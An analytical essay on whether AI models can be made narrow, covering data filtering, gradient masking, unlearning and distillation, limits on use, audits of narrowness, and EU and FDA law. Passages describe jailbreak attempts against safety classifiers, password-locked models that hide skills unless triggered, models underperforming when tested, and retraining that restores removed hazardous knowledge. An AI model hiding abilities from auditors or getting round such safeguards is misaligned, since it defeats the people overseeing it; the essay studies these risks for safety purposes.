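Besides pruning a finished network, developers can leave a subject out of the training data, direct what the model learns about it into weights that they later delete, or train a finished model to forget it. Researchers have tried all of these, nearly always to remove one dangerous subject from a general model while keeping the rest. If Microsoft's claim is about what the model can do, and not only how it is used, it requires removing every subject except medicine.

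Keeping only one domain is much harder than removing one. Suppose pretraining covers a hundred subjects, including medicine. To remove medicine, a developer has to recognise text about it, and the other ninety-nine subjects still supply language, arithmetic and common sense. To keep only medicine, the developer has to remove those ninety-nine, including several that medicine relies on. One subject may also depend on another without the reverse being true. For example, a model needs statistics to interpret a drug trial, but it can learn statistics without reading about drug trials. Removing medicine from a model that keeps statistics is therefore not evidence that another model could lose statistics and keep medicine.

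### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is data filtering, in which developers remove text on a subject before pretraining begins. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Software flagged documents that contained terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

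The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. Multiple-choice scores were harder to interpret because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing gives 25%. The researchers therefore had to discard the questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. A tester who wants to show that a medical model can't do law or chemistry would face the same problem.

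The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to break some of those safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training text, since the research materials they used had cost over $200,000 to create. Someone who wanted to teach a medical model to program would hardly face that obstacle, because the web is full of code.

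Filtering also seems to remove some abilities better than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, a developer could filter out virology much more easily than persuasion, since people try to persuade one another in almost every kind of text.

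### A model without medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, the subject closest to it. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about farming may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a document filter has to either keep the sentence or discard the article. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the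 model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers compared the computation used to train each filtered model with the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the filtered model used about 30 times as much when the researchers removed whole documents, and more than 7,000 times as much when they replaced tokens. Both ratios grew with the size of the model. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. One answered a patient's question by saying, incorrectly, that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

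Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate test, more aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything. The damage therefore depends on how aggressively the developer filters, and it appears first in the subjects closest to the removed domain.

This is good evidence that a general model can work without medical knowledge but, for the reasons above, weak evidence that a model can be good at medicine without general knowledge. The models were also too small to be good at medicine even without filtering.

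Filtered models could still learn medicine afterwards. Filtering left a wider gap in medicine as models grew, but larger models needed relatively less training to close it. When Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical papers, the largest caught up with their unfiltered counterparts after additional training that was a smaller fraction of their original training than the small models needed. *DETER* (2026), which also removed medicine, found that actively suppressing the subject throughout pretraining made it substantially harder to teach later than filtering documents alone did.

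### What the remaining data teaches

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain how both trends can hold at once. One of their experiments used models that predict the next move in records of chess games. When a player's king is under attack, the player is in check and has to deal with the threat. The researchers let the models read the replies to check but trained them on only a fraction f of those replies. They then compared models that predicted the rest of the game equally well. The odds that a model gave to a legal reply fitted the formula

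odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

The last term is what a model learns about escaping check from the rest of the game, such as how each piece moves. The estimated odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1) early in training but only 1.4% later. A model trained on every reply kept improving at escaping check, and one trained on none fell further behind. That explains why filtering looks more effective in better models.

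But the filtered model was also improving in ways that its score on the missing skill did not show. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing replies late in training, the model needed less than 8% of the data that a new model would have needed, and less than 1% by some ways of counting. They checked that this reduction was specific to the real rule by teaching an equally complicated rule with scrambled moves, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data.

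They also trained models on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check of a new game, these models gave a lot of probability to illegal moves. But among the legal replies, they ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on every reply to check. Removing all examples of replies to check therefore did little to weaken the models' judgement about which legal reply to choose.

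A test on the programming language Rust is closer to the medical case. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights after removing 97% of the documents about Rust. On a set of small programming tasks, 18% of its solutions compiled (the computer accepted them as valid code), compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. The researchers then continued its training on unfiltered data. The model closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that a new model had needed to reach the same level. Eventually 37% of its solutions compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

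This is consistent with the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues observed, because their 300 million tokens of retraining were about 0.055% of the original training, while the Rust model received as much as 13%. A filtered model may resist a small amount of retraining but not a larger amount. Judged against the amount of training a new model would need, the Rust filter did not make the model durably narrow. But the model had seen plenty of other programming languages, so a medical model that had never seen any code would probably take longer to learn Rust.

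### A filtered model in use

Developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, a powerful scientific model they have already released. Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA. It works like a language model, but it predicts the next chemical letter in a DNA sequence. It trained on more than 9 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). *Nature* published the work as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

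Evo 2 remained useful in medicine despite the exclusion. In tests on variants of a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at predicting which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion did weaken the model on human viruses, both in predicting their sequences and in related tasks. This was intended, but it presumably also makes Evo 2 less useful to researchers seeking treatments for those viruses.

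Like a chess engine, Evo 2 has narrow abilities because of the format it works in, which is DNA. Excluding pathogens from its training data addresses a different risk, that someone could misuse the model within biology.

The exclusion is a useful barrier, but some people may be able to remove it. Arc published the model's weights, so it can't stop others from training them further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests how robust such filtering is, using Evo 2 as its main case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that later training could narrow, and in one case close, the gap that filtering had left.

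### Steering a subject into weights that developers can delete

Data filters make mistakes, and any text they miss can teach the model the unwanted subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes a method that tolerates some of these mistakes. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, but gradient routing lets developers decide which weights each kind of example may change. They can confine what the model learns about an unwanted subject to one part of the network and delete that part after training.

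Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of the network for the unwanted subject, say biology, and treat each piece of text according to its label:

- Text that is clearly about biology changes only the reserved weights.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
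- Text with an uncertain label can change any weight.

Some of the uncertain text is about biology, but training on it mostly adjusts the reserved weights, because the model already relies mostly on those weights to predict biology text. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, the method removed more Spanish than data filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

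They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology from the model. It was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at other subjects, even when the filter had also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. General learning took about 6% more computation. Restoring the model's biology to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, about as many as the filtered models needed and seven times as many as were needed after a leading method of unlearning.

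A company could use such methods to offer different versions of one model. A hospital, for example, might get a version with medicine but without cybersecurity. Filtering requires a separate pretraining run for each version, whereas the methods in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) produce several versions from a single run, with abilities close to those of filtered models. The paper also suggests why a version with medicine alone would be harder to make. It criticises an earlier design, which gave each domain its own expert, for lacking a core shared by all domains. That design performed poorly when some domains had much less data than others. A purely medical model would have to do without the shared core, or relearn it from medical text.

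Developers also have to apply gradient masking from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tried masking alone on a model that had already learned some hazardous biology, and the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that subject after the researchers deleted the reserved part. Masking had kept new knowledge out of the other weights but had not removed what was already there, so the researchers had to add steps to move the old knowledge out and clean up what remained.

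### Unlearning and distillation

Most models in use have already learned the subjects that someone might want to remove. In unlearning, developers train such a model further so that it does badly on examples of the unwanted subject and well on examples of everything else. A simple version minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

where L_forget is the model's loss on the unwanted examples and L_retain is its loss on the others.

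Unlearning can be fairly selective. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), researchers removed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity from models, one field at a time. Each removal lowered scores mainly in that field. The parts of the models' internal activity used for the three fields overlapped only slightly, although the researchers caution against treating them as fully separate.

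Modest further training often restores an ability that unlearning removed. Marosi and Antal found that chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models that had learned and then lost it. The weights of the models that lost the skill evidently retained some trace of it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's answers can be a misleading test of whether an ability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical, on Korean text as well as English, so testing their answers would have shown little difference. But when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

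They also trained a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had imitated. The new network also learned Korean slowly, though not always as slowly, when it imitated a model that had learned Korean and then unlearned it. This kind of imitation, called distillation, passes on a model's behaviour but not the traces of old skills left in its weights, because the new network never receives those weights.

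Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the old one instead. They made a copy of the unlearned model, shrank its weights and added random noise, then repaired it by training it to imitate the undamaged model. More damage made the removal more lasting, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of perfect data filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This is encouraging for companies that already distil their models to make them cheaper, but the main experiments used models with only about 100 million weights.

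### Keeping only medicine

Like fine-tuning, further pretraining on one domain leaves most of a general model's other abilities in place. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models that their developers had specialized in coding and mathematics through extensive further pretraining. These models had forgotten a small to moderate amount in other areas, and larger models forgot less.

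Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, deliberately tried to remove everything except one domain. Nobody can list everything that a model knows, so they had the model generate varied text of its own and used that as a sample of its knowledge. They then minimised

L = λ · E_self[log p(x)] + (1 − λ) · E_med[−log p(x)],

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. The first average is over the model's own text and the second is over medical instructions and answers. Minimising the first term makes the model's usual output less probable, which pushes it towards giving every token the same chance. The second term protects medicine, and λ sets the balance. Here are the results for the largest model, which had 7 billion weights.

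| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (average of four tests) | 50.6% | 47.5% | varies |
| School mathematics problems | 71.3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| Broad knowledge | 44.2% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Easy science questions | 76.3% | 47.9% | 25% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 77.3% | 64.2% | 50% |

The model lost little ability in medicine and much more elsewhere, as separability requires. The general questions it could still handle included many about health, care and biology, which are close to medicine. In a similar experiment that kept mathematics instead, the models stayed good at mathematics.

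The model is still far from a medical superintelligence. It got fewer than half of the medical questions right, and most of them were multiple-choice. It also failed almost every school mathematics problem, and it is unclear whether it can still do arithmetic when the question is about a patient, such as calculating a dose. Sasaki and colleagues did not test programming.

The narrowness did not last either. After the unlearning, the model complied with almost no harmful requests, but a small amount of ordinary further training raised its compliance rate to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses abilities without erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will train again. A natural next step is to distil the unlearned model into a new network, as Lee and colleagues did, and see whether the narrowness lasts longer.

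Sasaki and colleagues also trained a network from random weights on the medical examples alone. It never learned to produce sensible language and scored almost zero. They conclude that a specialist has to start from a general model, but this goes further than the evidence, because they trained on only about 52,000 instructions. BioMedLM, which was trained from scratch on a far larger collection of biomedical papers, did learn to write and to answer some exam questions.

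### Whether a strong reasoner could rebuild the missing subject

All these methods limit what a model knows when training ends, but a model can also use what it reads afterwards. If it can work in a removed domain when given a manual, its abilities are not narrow. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood every combination of attacks.

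O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is a fair reply when the task is to look up one fact, but it is weaker when the task is to absorb and apply a thousand pages, which a strong model could do much faster than the person who supplied the pages.

How much missing knowledge a model could rebuild depends on the subject. It can't work out which of two drugs saves more lives by reasoning alone, because it needs trial results. Programming is easier to relearn, because a language's manual gives the rules and a model that can run its own programs can immediately check whether they work. So programming may be one of the easiest skills for a medical system to recover, even though it is the one that system needs least.

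Rathi and Radford raise a similar worry about their own method. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they suggest that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from documents they find with a search tool. The language models in the experiments above had at most about 7 billion weights and reasoned far less well than the systems that were proving open conjectures by autumn 2026, so the experiments can't show where such a reversal would begin.

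Even then, Rathi and Radford think filtering would help. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject has to work it out step by step, and if it does so in written reasoning, monitoring software has more chances to detect this. Developers could also restrict what the model reads and which tools it uses. A hospital could block programming manuals, for instance.

It could not block new research, though. A superhuman doctor would constantly have to learn from documents, including trial results published after its training and perhaps a single report of a new disease. A model that can learn about a disease from one report can probably learn a good deal of programming from a textbook.

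## Limits on use, audits and legal tests of narrowness

If a superhuman AI doctor could learn programming from a textbook, its developer might get more safety from limiting what the system can do than from limiting what it knows. Companies already limit capable models this way by restricting their actions, filtering the topics they will discuss, or choosing who may use them.

### A short list of acne treatments

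In October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and that Nolla's clinicians handle any other kind of drug.

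Physicians check the system less closely as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

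Suppose the list has ten treatments, none of them an opioid, and ordinary software checks each prescription against the list before sending it to a pharmacy. Then the model cannot prescribe an opioid through this system, whatever it outputs. The guarantee comes from the software check, so it holds equally for GPT-5 and for a small program that grades photographs of skin. A choice among ten treatments also carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, far too little to convey a computer program or a persuasive argument. If the AI also writes messages to patients, those can carry much more information, and the list doesn't restrict them.

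The list also cannot prevent a bad choice among the ten treatments. Physicians have to catch those, and in the last stage they could miss a wrong prescription that causes no reported side effect. With a 10% sample, the chance that they see at least one of k such prescriptions is 1 − 0.9^k, or 65% when there are ten, which is probably good enough for acne.

The legal limit is as narrow as the technical one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal, and every party has to sign any change. But it is much easier to get those signatures than to get a new model. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. If the app runs on a general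 model, that model may already have the skills for each extension.

This kind of limit gets weaker as the job gets bigger. Physicians can think through every item on a list of ten. But if a hospital let a system choose among 1,000 drugs, they would have to consider 499,500 possible pairs, even before doses, because some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. Whoever checks those choices would have to understand medicine about as well as the system does.

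### Filters and selected customers

A system that answers in ordinary language needs a different sort of limit. Developers often add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and replies and blocks any that look forbidden. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop a Claude model from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They generated 10,000 attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point.

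The classifier is a good barrier against people who use a hosted service, especially since the developer can close the accounts of those who keep trying to get around it. But anyone who copies the main model's weights can run it without the classifier.

Requests about computer security are harder to filter because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. For example, a defender may want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic therefore relied on choosing its customers for Claude Mythos Preview, offering it to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity.

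Those terms make Mythos Preview narrow in use, but they confine it to the domain where it is most dangerous, so protection depends on the partners' character and competence. The model also keeps its other abilities, including research assistance and office work. Anthropic's own staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, and the company also has a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Limits on customers reduce the number of people who could misuse such a model, but they do little about theft or what the model might do inside Anthropic's network.

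### What a failed test proves

Suppose Microsoft announced a medical model that was narrow in ability, and an outside auditor wanted to check. The auditor sets it some programming tasks and it fails them all. The difficulty is that a test score is only a lower bound on ability. If s(e) is the model's score when testers use elicitation method e, then its ability is

A = max_e s(e),

where the maximum runs over every method that a determined user could afford. Leaving luck aside, one high score proves that the model has the skill. A low score shows only that one method failed to bring it out.

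A model's score can vary widely with the method used to test it. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with a simpler prompt and 90.2% with an elaborate one, which nearly halved its errors without changing its weights. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools and software that picks the best of many attempts. Most raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. A model could therefore do badly on an audit's tasks this year and well on the same tasks next year, with the same weights.

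Statistics can at least tell the auditor how much one set of failures is worth. Say the auditor draws 300 tasks at random from a large collection of programs like the hospital password scanner, and the model completes none. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

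So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds on fewer than about 1% of such tasks. After n failures and no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. To lower it to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 tasks without a success. The same arithmetic applies to Nolla's safety target, since the true rate of serious adverse events could be almost 3% even if none occurred among 100 patients.

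A success rate of 1% may still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with code it is often easy to see which attempt worked. A 1% rate could also mean that the model solves one task in a hundred every time, and that task could be the one an attacker needs.

The tasks may also provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. Suppose they are 30 problems in ten wordings each, and the model solves each problem either in every wording or in none. The auditor then has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

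Above all, the bound covers only tasks like those in the collection, attempted with the elicitation that the auditor used. An auditor who sees a model fail three hundred Python tasks learns nothing about whether it could talk a nurse into giving up her password. Nobody has a list of every task outside medicine from which to draw a fair sample, so no auditor can directly test whether a model is weak at everything else. An auditor can test for a short list of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers and deceiving supervisors. A finding that the model lacks those skills would establish less than narrowness, but it would be more relevant to containment. Models might also underperform when tested, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

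### Ways to look beyond the answers

Prompting tests are cheap and need no access to the weights. An auditor who has the weights can also try training the model.

In a 2024 study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password the models appeared incompetent, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full hidden skill. An auditor who only asked the models questions could have missed that skill.

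Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a good result afterwards doesn't prove that the skill was there all along. To tell which happened, the auditor has to compare the model's learning speed with that of a control, a similar model that certainly never learned the skill. Lee and colleagues could do this with their small English and Korean models. For a medical superintelligence, a proper control would require another full pretraining run. An auditor who only needs to judge whether narrowness is durable can skip the control, because it doesn't matter where the skill came from.

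Training records are most useful for disproving a claim of narrowness. The data card for Microsoft's July cybersecurity model lists news, forums and shopping sites, which is reason enough to doubt that the model knows only about security. To support a claim of narrowness, an auditor would need records of every training stage, because a company could truthfully show a purely medical fine-tuning set and leave out that it had started from a general model.

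The auditor would also have to know that the records were genuine. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed protocols for checking this. The developer hands over its data and copies of the weights saved during training, and the auditor repeats parts of the run to see whether the results match those copies. Even accurate records don't show what a model worked out for itself, as Marosi and Antal's chess models worked out how to respond to check.

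Inspecting the model's internals would be the most direct method if the tools were better. An auditor could use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that respond to computer code. Finding some would be a good reason to test its programming ability more thoroughly, but a search that found none might only mean that the autoencoder had missed them.

The most convincing audit would combine these methods. The case for narrowness would be strong if the records contained no code, a skilled team failed to elicit any programming, and the model learned to program no faster than a control. An auditor who can only send prompts to a hosted service can't inspect the records or train the model, so their evidence would be much weaker.

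### Europe's test of generality

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has further duties, such as notifying the European Commission and keeping the model secure.

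The Act doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission gave a rough measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), summarised in its *General FAQ*. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement.

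The threshold isn't decisive either. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) points out that a model below it can still count as general-purpose and a model above it may not, depending on whether the model has "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. They do give examples of models too narrow to qualify, including ones that forecast the weather, transcribe speech or play chess.

One can estimate where a model stands with a common rule of thumb:

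training operations ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens).

BioMedLM, the small model trained only on biomedical papers, has 2.7 billion weights and processed roughly 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. Its training took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. Microsoft's July cybersecurity model trained on more than ten trillion tokens. Even if it used only 2 billion of its 137 billion weights for each token, its training took at least 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold. Microsoft sells it as a specialist, but by this rough measure it is a general-purpose model. The company could argue that it is too narrow to count, though the breadth of its training text would weaken that argument.

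The measure is easy to apply because it depends on the size of the training run and the kind of output, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to danger. Evo 2, the DNA model, has up to 40 billion weights and trained on over 9 trillion letters, so its training run was more than twenty times the threshold. It still doesn't meet the measure because it writes DNA instead of language, even though its developers were worried enough about misuse to leave dangerous pathogens out of its training data. European law may treat a narrow model more lightly, but this doesn't mean the model is safe.

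In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. The proposal did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

### America's test of intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first considers what a product is for. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, explains that a company's labelling and marketing claims can bring software under FDA regulation. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians, on four conditions. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that person review the basis for them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) covers the FDA's latest interpretation of these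 conditions, from January 2026.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency rejects the idea of licensing models, saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted by the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). A manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

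The paper does propose a test of narrowness, but only of narrowness in use. One of the ten kinds of benchmark it suggests would check whether a device stays within its scope. Testers would try hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject, and they would also mark a device down for refusing too much. A diagnostic assistant running on GPT-5 would do well if it always declined to write the password program, even if GPT-5 could write it. The author at Innolitics had already advised companies to constrain their products so that a user can't turn a medical device into ChatGPT, which is sensible advice because these products are often built on a general model.

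The FDA has noticed that this leaves a gap. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the risks in the agency's paper include manufacturers' limited view into other companies' foundation models. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, and asks how a device maker should detect and respond to a change in the underlying model. Retesting after each change would help with products like MAI-DxO, whose underlying model is meant to be replaceable. None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion that proposes no requirements.

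It isn't even settled whether state or federal government should do the checking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system is a medical device under FDA guidance.

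### Microsoft's diagnostic system under both laws

Under European law, GPT-5, the model beneath MAI-DxO, is clearly a general-purpose model. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-5, but the legal threshold of 10²³ operations is about what developers use to train a model with a billion weights, so GPT-5 must be far over it. Placing the model behind a medical procedure doesn't change its classification, because the definition applies regardless of how a provider sells the model. OpenAI bears the duties that come with the model.

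MAI-DxO is a system built on a model. Microsoft doesn't alter GPT-5's weights, so it doesn't become the provider of a new model. The guidelines suggest that tuning GPT-5 for medicine would make it a provider only if the tuning took more than a third of the computation used for the original training. If Microsoft ran the system on its own MAI-Base-2 instead, it would be responsible for both the model and the system.

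In the United States the classification is nearly the reverse. GPT-5 isn't a medical device as long as OpenAI offers it as a general tool, but MAI-DxO could well be one if Microsoft sold it for diagnosis. The consultancy Hardian Health argues in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that a language model which gives a single, specific diagnosis may fail one of the conditions for exemption, and MAI-DxO ends every case with a diagnosis. This is disputable, because the FDA has said it will not enforce its rules against some software that gives only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The case for exempting a version that talked directly to patients, as in the planned Boston study, would be weaker, since the exemption is for software that advises professionals.

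Neither law would make Microsoft prove that its medical system can't write code. European law does give the company some reason to build a model that can't, because a model without significant generality would escape the duties placed on general-purpose models. The FDA's approach gives it no such reason, because the agency would judge a model limited to medicine by the same standards as a general model with the same label and performance.
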